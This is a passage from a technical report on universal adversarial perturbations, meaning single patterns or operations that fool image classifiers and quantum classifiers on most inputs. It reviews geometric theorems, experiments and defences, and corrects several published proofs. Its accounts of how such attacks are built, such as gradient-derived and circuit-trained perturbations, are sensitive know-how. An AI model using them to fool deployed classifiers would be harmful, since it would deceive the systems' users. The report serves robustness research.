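Each proof in the premises table shows that some point near a given input has a different or wrong label, but the direction to that point can differ from one input to the next. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that if two classifiers disagree on only a small fraction δ of images, then most images have a perturbation that fools both. The guaranteed share of images is only 2δ lower than for one classifier. This helps to explain why perturbations transfer between classifiers, but the perturbation can still differ from image to image,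 so the theorem doesn't show that UAPs exist.

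## Does concentration produce one perturbation that fools most inputs?

A UAP must use the same direction for every input, but the concentration theorems guarantee only that nearly every input has some error nearby. Two textbook results for Gaussian inputs show how different these two conditions can be. The comparison below is this report's own derivation.

### A floor for one attacker and a ceiling for the other

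Suppose an input X consists of n values, each drawn independently from a standard bell curve, and the classifier's error region E has probability p. Both attackers can move an input by up to ε in ℓ2 distance, and succeed if it lands in E. As before, Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The input-specific attacker succeeds on every input in the ε-expansion of E.

1. Let H be a half-space with the same probability as E, for example all inputs whose first value exceeds −Φ⁻¹(p).
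2. Expanding H by ε moves its flat boundary by ε, so the expansion has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε).
3. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no set of probability p has a smaller expansion than a half-space. The attacker therefore succeeds on at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε) of inputs.

The universal attacker adds one vector v of length ε to every input, which moves the centre of the distribution from 0 to v.

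1. The success rate is the probability of E under the shifted distribution.
2. At a point x, the shifted density divided by the original density is exp(v · x − ε²/2). This ratio depends only on how far x lies in the direction of v, and it grows with that distance.
3. Let H now be the half-space of probability p that lies furthest in the direction of v. The part of H outside E and the part of E outside H have equal probability under the original distribution. The ratio is higher everywhere in H than anywhere outside it, so H gains at least as much from the shift as E does. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the best test between two hypotheses.
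4. After the shift, H has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε). The attacker therefore succeeds on at most that share of inputs, whatever v is.

Together, these give

P[X + v is in E] ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε) ≤ P[X is within ε of E].

Concentration gives a lower bound on the input-specific attacker's success rate. The universal attacker's success rate can't exceed the input-specific attacker's, but concentration doesn't imply that it comes close.

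### Two error regions of the same size

Both examples have 10,000 dimensions, a typical input length of 100 and an error rate of 1%. In the first, the error region is a half-space. In the second, it is everything outside a ball centred on the origin, with a radius of about 101.6 so that 1% of inputs fall outside it.

| Length of perturbation | Half-space: separate perturbations | Half-space: best shared one | Outside of a ball: separate perturbations | Outside of a ball: any shared one |
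|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.05% |
| 2.33 | 50% | 50% | 83% | 1.1% |
| 18.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

With the half-space, the nearest error is in the same direction for every input, so one shared perturbation works as well as a separate one for each input. With the ball, the nearest error lies directly away from the centre, which is a different direction for each input. Perturbing each input separately by 1.65 is enough to move half of them out of the ball, but a shared perturbation of that length raises the error rate only from 1% to about 1.05%.

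In 10,000 dimensions, nearly all inputs are almost perpendicular to any fixed v, so adding v barely changes their length. It changes the squared length of x by 2v · x + ε². For ε = 1.65, v · x is typically about 1.65 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, so the length of x changes by only about 0.01 to 0.03, when it has to grow by 1.65. The gap widens as the dimension rises. With 150,528 values, pushes of 1.65 chosen separately for each input still take half the inputs out of the ball, while a shared push has to be about 36 long to do the same.

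For Gaussian inputs and a fixed error rate, the half-space is therefore the best possible shape for defending against input-specific attacks and the worst possible one for defending against UAPs. A small UAP requires each input to have a nearby error, and these errors must lie in directions that many inputs share.

### Flat boundaries that face the same way

In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved two theorems about when one perturbation fools most inputs. For an input x, let r(x) be the shortest perturbation that changes its label. It meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so its direction gives the boundary's orientation near x. For simplicity, both theorems assume that r(x) has length 1 for every input.

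Their flat model assumes that the boundary near each input is at least as close as a flat one would be. More exactly, if |r(x) · v| ≥ 1, then x + v or x − v has a new label. The theorem also assumes that the vectors r(x) nearly fit into a subspace S with m dimensions, so that the part of each r(x) inside S has length at least 1 − ξ. Then there is a vector v of length at most

√(e·m) / (δ(1 − ξ))

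such that, for at least 1 − δ of inputs, x + v or x − v has a new label.

The proof picks v at random from S. A random direction in an m-dimensional space has a component of about 1/√m along any given direction, so v usually crosses the boundary once its length is a few times √m. By the same reasoning, random noise in the full space needs a length of about √n. In the half-space example, all the vectors r(x) are parallel, so m = 1, and in the ball example they span all 10,000 dimensions.

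The result is weaker than showing that a UAP exists, because the sign of v can differ between inputs. In the earlier toy example with inputs at +1 and −1, v fools every input if its sign can vary, but only half of them if its sign is fixed. For a linear classifier with L classes, the normals to the boundaries between pairs of classes span only L − 1 dimensions, so a fairly short v is enough.

Published measurements allow a rough estimate of the alignment in a real network. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, computed a near-minimal perturbation for each of 2,000 ImageNet images on AlexNet, and its average ℓ2 length was 64 on the 0–255 scale. The original UAP for CaffeNet, a close variant, had a length of 2,000. Random noise would have had to be about ten times longer still, or 20,000. If the boundary were flat, noise would need to be about √n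 times as long as the shortest perturbation. For AlexNet's 154,587 input values that is 393 × 64, or about 25,000, so the estimate is of the right order. The UAP is about 30 times as long as a separate perturbation and a tenth as long as noise, so the directions seem to be partly shared. (The 2,000 was a budget and not the shortest length that would work, so the true sharing may be greater.)

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't think the flat model explains this fully. In deep networks, describing the vectors r(x) takes more dimensions than there are classes, so the perturbation length in the bound is too large to explain the UAPs that attackers find.

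### Curved boundaries

The other theorem uses the boundary's curvature. A boundary is positively curved along a direction if it bends towards the input on both sides. An attacker who moves along such a direction, at right angles to r(x), reaches the boundary whichever way they step.

The theorem looks at slices through x, each containing r(x) and one direction v from an m-dimensional subspace S. It assumes that, for at least 1 − β of the directions in S, the part of the slice with x's label fits inside a disc that touches the boundary at x + r(x). A number κ sets the size of the disc, whose radius is 1/(2κ). (A caption in the paper gives 1/κ, but the inequality in the theorem describes a disc half that size.) Then some vector of length at most

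√(2 ln(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

changes the label of at least 1 − δ − β of inputs. This is a true UAP, with one sign for every input. The proof is again constructive, since a random vector of this length from S usually works. The vectors r(x) can face in any direction, because only the curved directions need to be shared.

The ball example is a useful check because a ball's surface curves around the inputs in every direction. If every input were 1.65 from the surface, the disc's radius would be about 62 times the shortest perturbation (101.6/1.65). The theorem then gives a length of about 22 for fooling half the inputs, not far above the true 18. The perturbation is this long because the ball is so large that its surface curves only slightly near each input. With a disc of radius 2 and a 50-dimensional subspace, the bound for fooling 80% of inputs (taking β = 0) is only 3.2 times the shortest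 perturbation.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then looked for such a subspace in LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10.

1. For each of 100 training images, they found the nearest boundary point and computed the matrix of second derivatives there, which describes the curvature.
2. They averaged the matrices and took the directions with the largest positive values as the subspace.
3. They measured the curvature along random directions in this subspace for 1,000 validation images. It was clearly positive on average when the subspace was small.
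4. They drew random vectors from the subspace, scaled them to a fifth of the length that random noise needs to fool most images, and added them to validation images.

These random vectors fooled nearly 85% of the images. The original UAP algorithm needed at least 2,000 training images to reach a similar rate. Vectors from a subspace built from the r(x) alone fooled fewer images. On LeNet and CaffeNet, UAPs from the original algorithm pointed in directions along which the decision boundary was strongly curved, although the algorithm does not explicitly use curvature. The boundary was nearly flat along random directions.

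The subspace also explains why one network can have many different UAPs, since random vectors from it are nearly perpendicular to each other. LeNet's subspace overlaps with that of another network, NiN, which would explain why UAPs transfer between networks.

Later measurements raise some doubt about the curvature figures. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested a curvature formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis on spheres, whose curvatures are known. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, every curvature should be 1, but the average error was about 150. The printed formula omits a step that scales the gradient to length 1. The 2017 work may not have had this problem, because it describes a proper projection onto the boundary. Paiton and colleagues also allow that earlier studies may have got the right values in their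 own settings.

With their own method, Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point they examined. In ordinarily trained networks, the average curvature tended to be negative. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem needs positive curvature only in a small subspace shared across images, whereas they chose their directions separately for each image. The 85% fooling rate shows directly that a small subspace contains many UAPs, whether or not the matrix measured curvature correctly, though the evidence that curvature is the cause is weaker.

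The same study found that each image has many adversarial directions of its own. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the search found 50 perpendicular directions that led to an error. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the tenth direction still fooled the network on about 90% of test images at an ℓ2 length of 0.25. These large sets of directions make overlap between images easier but don't guarantee it. In the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, a random direction has only about 13% of its length inside a given 50-dimensional subspace.

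### How much of the gradient a subspace captures

The discs in the curvature theorem are hard to check in practice. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) replaces them with quantities that a tester can measure. It considers a two-class classifier with a score f(x). The attacker tries to lower a positive score to zero or below, and can only move within a subspace V.

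Dohmatob and colleagues call a subspace V adversarially viable, with parameters α and δ, if the projection of f's gradient onto V is at least α times as long as the gradient itself for at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs. If V is perpendicular to the gradient, small steps within V hardly change the score.

They give two ways to find such a subspace. A random one with k of the n dimensions captures about √(k/n) of the gradient's length, which is 10% for 100 dimensions out of 10,000. A better choice uses the main directions of the gradients. If s is the share of the gradients' variance along the top k directions, the subspace is viable with δ = (1 − s)/(1 − α²) for any α below √s. For example, if a single direction has 90% of the variance, at least half of the gradient's length lies along it for about 87% of inputs.

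The bound on the damage then compares two lengths. The margin m(x) = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ is the distance to the boundary if the score falls at a steady rate. If the gradient changes smoothly and is not too weak, then for small enough ε,

fooling rate of V ≥ P[m(X) ≤ αε/2] − δ − γ,

where γ is the share of inputs with a weak gradient. If the gradient is nearly constant around each input, a sharper version applies. Suppose it changes by at most θ and has length at least β. A step of length ε inside V then lowers the score enough whenever m(x) ≤ (α − θ/β)ε. (The printed theorem has 1 − θ/(αβ) in place of α − θ/β. This omits a factor of α and contradicts the paper's own upper bound when V is at an angle to the gradient of a linear classifier.)

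The upper bound shows that alignment is necessary in some cases. If f is convex and V never captures more than a share a of the gradient, the fooling rate is at most P[m(X) ≤ aε]. An attacker with a poorly aligned subspace therefore needs a correspondingly larger ε.

A high fooling rate is easier to reach here than with a UAP, because the attacker can choose a different step within V for each input. If V has many dimensions, the attack is still input-specific. If V has one dimension, the attacker can choose only the sign and length of each step. This is close to a UAP, because inputs with the same label usually need a push in the same direction if their gradients are aligned.

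Dohmatob and colleagues tested the bounds on small two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and on a LeNet trained to tell handwritten zeros from eights. The measured fooling rates were above the lower bounds in every case. They also computed the gradient directions for 1,000 examples and used the most common direction as a UAP. One direction stood out from the rest in each model, and the fooling rate on separate test inputs rose quickly with the budget. All the tasks had two classes, so the results give little evidence about how well one direction would work on ImageNet.

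### Inputs that fill a whole region

Dohmatob and colleagues derive a UAP from high-dimensional geometry alone in one setting. Suppose the inputs from one class are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and everything outside has another label. Then a shift of length ε in any direction moves at least 1 − exp(−nε²/8) of the inputs out of the ball. With n = 10,000, a shift of length 0.06 moves at least 98.9% of them out. A further theorem covers any closed, bounded region. It guarantees that at least one direction works, with a bound that depends on the region's volume.

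This seems to conflict with the Gaussian example, in which a shared shift had to be 18% of the ball's radius to move half the inputs out of the ball. When the inputs are spread evenly, a shift of 1.35% is enough because they are closer to the boundary. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is just under its surface, and in 10,000 dimensions half the inputs are within 0.007% of the radius from the surface. In the Gaussian example, a typical input is 1.6% of the radius away. Dohmatob and colleagues conjecture that the inputs need not be spread evenly, as long as no part of the region is nearly empty.

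The theorem has a further weakness for images, because leaving the cube of valid pixel values counts as a change of label. Suppose a classifier gives every possible image the same label, and images are spread evenly over the cube. Adding 0.0001 to each of an image's 150,528 values pushes at least one value above 1 in all but about three images in ten million, so nearly all of them count as fooled. A real system would clip those values to 1, and no perturbation can change this classifier's label.

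### UAPs as features the network has learned

The geometric theorems assume aligned boundaries but don't explain why training produces them. One explanation is that a UAP contains features the network uses to recognise a class.

Jetley and colleagues ran the same curvature analysis separately for each class. Adding a component along a class's most positively curved directions moved images into that class, almost regardless of what they showed. For example, a faint diamond pattern caused a deer to be classified as a frog. Negatively curved directions moved images out of the class, and flat directions had almost no effect.

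They then kept only the images' components along chosen directions. The networks could still classify many images using relatively few of the most curved directions, while the flattest ones contributed little. Perturbations from several attacks, including UAPs, were also concentrated in the directions most useful for classification. These results are the evidence for their claim that networks are vulnerable along the directions they use to classify.

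In the original experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added a UAP to ImageNet images and found that GoogLeNet assigned most of them to a handful of dominant labels. They suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images. The features account gives a simple explanation, which is that the UAP contains strong evidence for those labels.

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) tested how useful these features are, using targeted UAPs on ten groups of ImageNet classes.

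1. For each training image, they picked a target class at random.
2. They added a perturbation that made an existing network predict that class, and changed the image's label to match.
3. They trained a new network on these images, which mostly looked mislabelled to a person, and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

Only the perturbations in the training images were related to the new labels. The new network classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly when trained with input-specific perturbations, and 23.2% when trained with UAPs. Guessing would give 10%. UAPs therefore contain some information about the classes, but much less than input-specific perturbations do. The low score may also be partly because a shared pattern gives the new network fewer different examples to learn from.

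The information faded as more images shared a perturbation. Accuracy was 74.5% with one image per perturbation, 57.4% with 8, 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256. (The team used fixed training settings for the shared patterns in this comparison, which is why the last figure is below 23.2%.)

People can recognise patterns in UAPs more easily than in input-specific perturbations. Park and colleagues could see birds, cars and the heads of dogs and cats in magnified UAPs. When they cut the UAPs into patches and tested each one, the most recognisable patches were also the most effective. UAPs kept some of their effect when shifted horizontally or vertically, whereas input-specific perturbations did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. This fits Mummadi and colleagues' suggestion that a universal attacker can only add structure to an image.

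The two accounts are compatible, and Jetley and colleagues use the first to argue for the second. However, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recommend suppressing the shared curved subspace as a defence, perhaps with a penalty during training, while Jetley and colleagues expect any such suppression to reduce accuracy.

They illustrate this with a filter that shrinks each image and enlarges it again. On AlexNet, shrinking from 227 to 100 pixels a side lowered clean accuracy from 57.75% to 48.1%. Input-specific perturbations made for the unfiltered network then fooled it on only 41.65% of images instead of all of them. But making those perturbations ten times as long, though still very small compared with the image, raised the rate to 88.3%. The filter had removed some useful directions and left the network vulnerable along the others.

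### How training changes the alignment

In both accounts, the alignment is a property of the trained network, not of high-dimensional space. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, show that it follows directly from the weights. They replaced each network's nonlinear steps with linear ones, which reduces the network to a single matrix, and took a perturbation for each class from the matrix's rows, without using any images or search. At a budget of 10/255, these perturbations changed between 34% and 52% of labels on five ImageNet networks, although the attacker has to know each image's class to pick the right perturbation.

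Gupta and colleagues also measured how adversarial training changes alignment. They computed a separate perturbation for each MNIST test image and found the five directions that these perturbations had most in common. Random combinations of the five fooled an ordinary network on 36% of other images, but an adversarially trained network on only 1.7%. Part of this drop must occur because the second network is harder to fool in any direction. But the perturbations computed against it were also spread over more directions, which is better evidence that the alignment itself had weakened.

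Gupta and colleagues also tried to fit one flat surface to the whole boundary between each pair of classes. It fit well for 38 of 81 boundaries in the ordinary network and for none in the adversarially trained one. This seems to contradict Paiton and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter. The likely explanation is that Paiton and colleagues measured flatness close to each image. A boundary can be nearly flat around every image and still face a different way at each one, like the surface of a very large ball. Both changes would make UAPs less effective, because the attacker would lose the shared curved directions as well as the shared flat ones. The two studies measured different networks, so testing this explanation would require taking both measurements on the same network.

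The size of the shared subspace also explains why training on a few stored UAPs helps little. In their original work, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F for five more epochs on images perturbed with UAPs from a pool of ten. A new UAP still fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before the extra training. Their later analysis attributes this to the many other directions in the subspace.

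A network loses less accuracy from suppressing the whole subspace if it can classify without the features that UAPs exploit. The experiments by Park and colleagues suggest that these features have limited value, which would explain why universal adversarial training reduces clean accuracy less than ordinary adversarial training does. Universal adversarial training reduces clean accuracy more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the features matter more when there are more classes to tell apart.

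## Where the claim of exponentially small perturbations comes from

In the theorems about spheres and cubes, the perturbation shrinks relative to the image like 1/√n, where n is the number of values in the image. Some researchers make the much stronger claim that an exponentially small perturbation is enough. That claim comes from work on quantum classifiers, which sort data on a quantum computer, and it means that the perturbation shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits.

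### Qubits and random states

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state consists of two complex numbers, the amplitudes, whose squared sizes add up to 1 and give the probabilities of reading 0 or 1. The state of n qubits has one amplitude for every string of n bits, or d = 2ⁿ amplitudes, so 30 qubits have about a billion. The squared sizes still add up to 1, so each state is a point on a sphere of radius 1, in a space whose number of dimensions doubles with every extra qubit.

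A quantum computer changes states with unitary operations, which are reversible and, like rotations, preserve the distance between any two states. A Haar-random operation is drawn uniformly from all unitary operations. Applying one to a fixed starting state gives a state that is equally likely to be anywhere on the sphere.

### One classifier

Liu and Wittek (2019), in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*, applied concentration of measure to these random inputs. They represent each input by the d by d matrix of the operation that prepares it. Their metric is the Hilbert–Schmidt distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the entries of two matrices. With this distance, the random matrices form a normal Lévy family:

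α(ε) ≤ √2 · exp(−dε²/4).

The rest is the two-stage argument of Mahloujifar and colleagues, which goes from the existing errors to half the inputs and then to nearly all of them. Suppose the classifier is wrong on a share μ of random inputs. To keep the share of inputs within ε of an error below R, the budget must satisfy

ε² < (4/d) · ln[2/(μ(1 − R))].

Since d doubles with each qubit, this limit on ε falls by a factor of √2 per qubit. The result requires μ > 0, which Liu and Wittek expect to hold for almost any classifier that learns from examples.

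Liu and Wittek also conclude that someone who gets quantum states from an untrusted supplier has to test them very precisely to rule out such small changes. They calculate that this takes at least on the order of d⁴ copies of the state, which would cancel many of the speed advantages people hope to get from quantum classifiers.

That figure is too high because the proof relies on a false inequality, ε² ≥ 2d(1 − F), where ε is the distance between two matrices and F is the overlap between the states they prepare (1 for identical states, 0 for perpendicular ones). A quarter turn that takes one basis state to another is a counterexample, since F = 0 but the matrix distance is only 2, however large d is. The state moves by at most ε, so the correct bound is F ≥ 1 − ε²/2, which lowers the requirement to the order of d² copies. Ignoring constants, that is about a million copies for 10 qubits instead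 of a trillion, though the number still grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

The mistake affects the rate that others quote. West, Tsang and colleagues (2023) state in *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* that the distance from a random state to the nearest adversarial example falls like 1/2ⁿ. That can't be true of every classifier. Suppose a classifier labels states by whether one amplitude is larger or smaller than its median size. A typical amplitude is about 1/√d, where d = 2ⁿ, so the distance needed to change a typical state's label falls like 1/√d, or 1/2^(n/2).

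### Several classifiers

The phrase "an exponentially small adversarial perturbation" appears in the work of Gong and Deng (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers*. Their Theorem 1 extends the result to k classifiers with the same kind of random inputs and the same distance. If μ is the lowest error rate among the classifiers, at least a share R₀ of inputs is at risk from all k of them when

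ε² ≥ (4/d) · ln[2k/(μ(1 − R₀))].

The proof combines concentration with a union bound, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities.

1. For each classifier, choose ε large enough that at most (1 − R₀)/k of the inputs are further than ε from its error region.
2. Add up these shares over the k classifiers. At most 1 − R₀ of the inputs are far from at least one error region.
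3. The remaining inputs, at least R₀ of the total, are within ε of every classifier's error region.

With eight classifiers, an error rate of 1% and R₀ = 50%, each classifier may leave 6.25% of inputs out of reach. The table gives the resulting ε.

| Qubits | Amplitudes | ε from the published formula | ε after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.0055 | 0.0078 |
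| 30 | about 1 billion | 0.00017 | 0.00024 |

The correction is needed because the perturbation has two stages, with lengths ε₁ and ε₂. Its squared length is (ε₁ + ε₂)², but both Liu and Wittek and Gong and Deng use ε₁² + ε₂². Liao, Convy and colleagues (2021), in *Robust in Practice*, add the lengths instead. For k classifiers, their version becomes

ε ≥ (2/√d) · (√ln(√2/μ) + √ln(√2 · k/(1 − R₀))).

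This makes ε about 40% larger in the example but does not change the exponential decline. Fooling more classifiers requires only a slightly larger ε. For 10 qubits, the published formula gives an ε of 0.15 for one classifier and 0.18 for eight.

A more serious gap between the theorem and its usual description is that an input within ε of every error region has a nearby state that fools each classifier, but these may be different states. If two classifiers never err on the same state, no altered input can fool both, however large the perturbation. A single altered input that fools every classifier is guaranteed only if their error regions all share a common part, and the size of that part then replaces μ. Gong and Deng cover this case in their supplement. By their published formula, a shared region of only 0.1% would again give an ε of about 0.18 at 10 qubits.

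Even then, the result would concern universal adversarial examples, where each input can still have its own perturbation. Theorem 1 therefore provides no evidence that a small UAP exists.

### One operation applied to every input

Gong and Deng consider UAPs separately, in their Theorem 2. A quantum attacker can't simply add a pattern to a state, so the shared perturbation is a single unitary operation applied to every input. For Haar-random inputs, this operation leaves the average error rate exactly the same.

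The reason is symmetry. The inputs that a unitary operation moves into the error region are the error region moved back by the inverse operation. A unitary operation doesn't change the size of a region, so this set has the same probability as the original errors, whether the perturbation is large or small.

The two theorems therefore lead to opposite conclusions for the same random inputs. With 20 qubits and an error rate of 1%, an attacker who can tailor the perturbation to each input needs a budget of less than 0.01 to put half the inputs at risk, while one who must use the same operation for all of them gains nothing on average with any budget. The gap is wider than in the earlier Gaussian example, where a long enough shared shift could push inputs out of the ball.

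The error rate on a finite sample can differ from the average. For 1,000 random inputs, the measured error rate has a 95% chance of being within 4.3 percentage points of the original rate, provided the attacker chooses the operation before the inputs are drawn. An operation fitted to a particular sample could cause more errors on that sample.

The second part of Theorem 2 may have added to the confusion. Under it, the expected error rate without an attack, averaged over all possible correct answers and training sets, would approach 100% exponentially fast as the number of qubits grows. This can't hold for two labels. With no training data, the formula gives an average error rate of at least 1 − 2/d for any classifier. But swapping a classifier's two labels turns all its errors into correct answers, so the original and swapped versions can't both be wrong nearly all the time.

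### Exponential in qubits, polynomial in pixels

Amplitude encoding, the most compact common way to load an image into a quantum computer, rescales the image to length 1 and uses the rescaled values as amplitudes. An image with 150,528 values needs 18 qubits, because 17 qubits provide only 131,072 amplitudes and 18 provide 262,144.

With 18 qubits and the same settings as before, the published formula gives an ε of 0.011 and the corrected one gives 0.016. The figure for an ordinary sphere was about 0.015. Doubling the number of values in an image adds one qubit and reduces ε by 29%. The perturbation therefore shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pixels, as it does for ordinary classifiers. The decrease looks exponential in the number of qubits only because amplitude encoding stores exponentially many values in them.

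### Attacks on simulated quantum classifiers

Gong and Deng tested both kinds of universality on eight small quantum classifiers, simulated on ordinary computers. Two were quantum versions of convolutional networks, and the other six were layered circuits of different depths. In one task, the classifiers sorted images of handwritten digits, each 16 by 16 pixels and encoded in eight qubits. They show altered images of a 1 and a 9 that fooled all eight classifiers. The altered images had a fidelity of about 96% with the originals. Fidelity measures overlap, and 100% means identical.

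In the other task, the inputs were quantum data, the lowest-energy states of a chain of magnetic spins, and the classifiers had to identify which of two phases the chain was in. At a budget of 0.18, an attacker could alter 37% of test states so that all three classifiers in a group misclassified them. Part of this was ordinary error, since all eight classifiers misclassified 5 of the 100 test states before any attack. When the attacker knew only one classifier in the group, the attack still worked, but on fewer states.

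Shared operations had to be larger. Gong and Deng's digit examples have a fidelity of about 78%, and the change is visible. On the spin chain, accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew, then levelled off at about 50%. Gong and Deng relate this plateau to Theorem 2, but that theorem is about random states, and the classifier's error rate on spin states was only about 5% before the attack. A simpler explanation is that the operation pushed nearly every state towards the same label, which is wrong for half of them when two classes are equally common.

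*Generating Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers* (Anil, Vinod and Narayan, 2024) introduces a stronger attack, QuGAP. Whereas the earlier method searches only a single layer of near-identity operations, QuGAP trains a much deeper circuit to cause errors, with a penalty for low fidelity. The table gives the share of correctly classified inputs that were misclassified after the attack. The digit images were only 8 by 8 pixels, encoded in six qubits.

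| Minimum average fidelity | Spin chain, earlier method | Spin chain, QuGAP | Digits, earlier method | Digits, QuGAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 6.4% | 54.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 9.4% | 54.9% | 0% | 12.6% |
| 80% | 13.4% | 54.9% | 0% | 36.7% |
| 70% | 23.3% | 54.9% | 0.2% | 55.0% |

The spin chain shows that small UAPs can exist for quantum classifiers when the inputs are not random. On the digits, neither method found a UAP that kept 90% fidelity. These machines are too small to test how the required perturbation changes at 20 or 30 qubits.

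Anil and colleagues also attacked images by adding a pattern to their pixels before encoding. Theorem 2 doesn't cover this attack. The encoder rescales the sum to length 1, so adding a long pattern moves all the images towards that pattern, which no unitary operation could do. Anil and colleagues prove that a long enough pattern makes the classifier give every image the same label. But for images of 16 by 16 pixels, their condition requires a pattern at least 1,000 times as long as the image, which would hide the picture. Much smaller patterns worked in practice. As the allowed pattern size grew, the error rate levelled off at about 50% with two classes and 75% with four, as it would if every image received the same label.

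### States that encode real images

Encoded photographs do not resemble Haar-random states. Gong and Deng themselves note that real inputs "may only occupy a tiny subspace of the whole Hilbert space" (the space of all possible states), and that this leaves room for defence.

Liao and colleagues worked out what the theorems imply for such inputs. Their encoding uses one qubit per pixel, with amplitudes cos(πu/2) and sin(πu/2) for a pixel of brightness u between 0 and 1. An image of n pixels becomes a state with 2ⁿ amplitudes, all determined by only n numbers. A Haar-random state has zero probability of encoding an image in this way.

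This makes the random-state theorem hard to apply to, for example, a classifier that tells zeros from ones. If the classifier puts everything that isn't an image of a digit into a third class, that class has all the probability and the theorem guarantees nothing. If it instead divides the whole space evenly between "zero" and "one", the theorem applies, but its guarantee is about random states and could hold even if every real image were far from the boundary.

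Liao and colleagues therefore assume, like Fawzi and colleagues, that images come from a smooth generator with Gaussian inputs. They encode the images as quantum states and measure perturbations with the trace norm, which reflects how well the best measurement can tell two states apart. For balanced classes, the resulting upper limit on robustness falls only as 1/√n, where n is the number of qubits.

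The 1/√n rate assumes that a step of a given size in the generator's input changes the pixels by a fixed total amount, however many pixels there are. If larger images change by the same amount per pixel, the total grows with n and the limit need not fall at all. The result no longer proves that robustness must fall exponentially, but because it is only an upper limit, a particular classifier could still be far more fragile.

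The next table compares the rates for different inputs. The first two rows use the distance between states and the third uses the trace norm, which is about twice that distance for small changes.

| Inputs | Qubits for 150,528 image values | Rate in qubits (n) | Rate in image values (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, amplitude encoding | 18 | 1/2^(n/2) | 1/√N |
| Random states, one qubit per value | 150,528 | 1/2^(n/2) | 1/2^(N/2) |
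| Smoothly generated images, one qubit per value | 150,528 | 1/√n | 1/√N |

The perturbation is exponentially small in the number of image values only in the second row, where almost none of the states encode an image.

Liao and colleagues also propose a defence based on this restriction. Before classifying a state, the defender measures many copies of it one qubit at a time, finds the image whose encoding fits the measurements best, and classifies that image instead. This guarantees a minimum robustness against arbitrary changes to the state, but that minimum can be very small. For example, if turning a 100-pixel image into a realistic image with a different label takes a perturbation of trace norm 1, the guarantee covers arbitrary perturbations only up to about 0.0013.

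### Secret random encodings

Another defence hides the state from the attacker. In *Enhancing quantum adversarial robustness by randomized encodings*, Gong, Yuan and colleagues (2024) consider a sender and a receiver who share a secret list of unitary operations. The sender applies one of them to each state, and the receiver reverses it before classifying the state. An attacker who tampers with the state in transit knows the classifier but not which operation the sender chose.

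If the secret operation is E and the attacker applies U, the original state goes through E, then U, then the reverse of E before it reaches the classifier. A change that the attacker designed for one direction therefore acts in a random one. Gong and colleagues prove that the attacker's gradient averages zero over the possible encodings and that its variance shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. They describe the gradient as falling like 1/d, but for standard quantum gates their bound shows that the variance falls like 1/d. The typical gradient then falls like 1/√d, the same rate as the perturbations in the random-state theorems, which weakens their argument that the gradient vanishes faster than the perturbations.

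In their tests, Athalye and colleagues treated a missing gradient as a warning sign, because attackers could work around it. Here the protection depends on keeping the encoding secret. Gong and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the encoding can undo it, add the perturbation and encode the state again. They recommend changing encodings often so that nobody can learn them from samples. The defence also has to begin before the attack, so it could disrupt a UAP that acts on quantum states in transit, but not a sticker on a camera lens or a pattern added to the pixels before encoding.

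Gong and colleagues also study a weaker attacker, who can alter qubits only one at a time. For random inputs in which each qubit has its own independent state, changing a fraction of the qubits on the order of 1/√n is enough to put many inputs at risk. This result, too, is for perturbations chosen separately for each input. To defend against this attacker, they spread each qubit's information over several physical qubits with a secret error-correcting code, which can repair some of the changes. Adding layers of the code strengthens the protection, and the number needed grows only as log log n.

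Recent work pays more attention to particular machines and datasets. The review *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, 2026) reports that how well defences borrowed from ordinary machine learning work depends on the quantum model and the encoding. It also describes attacks on the circuit, the measurements and the hardware, which a defence against altered inputs would not cover. *Adversarial Robustness of Partitioned Quantum Classifiers* (Kananian and Jacobsen, 2025) examines one such case, in which an attacker interferes between parts of a circuit that run on separate processors. *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) defines robustness for each input state and measures robust accuracy over a dataset. Robust accuracy depends on the states in the dataset, so a classifier can score well even if nearly all random states are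 close to an error.

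## Checking whether real images meet the theorems' conditions

The theorems about ordinary classifiers apply to photographs only if photographs are spread out enough. Several teams have tried to measure this, and their results suggest that the theorems guarantee almost nothing for real images. Attackers still fool classifiers on those images, though, and do so more easily at higher resolution.

### The check as a procedure

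The check has two versions because there are two kinds of theorem. One kind starts from the classifier's existing errors, and depends on how much the ε-expansion adds to a set of images:

1. Choose a norm, a budget ε and an error rate α that good classifiers reach, such as 5%.
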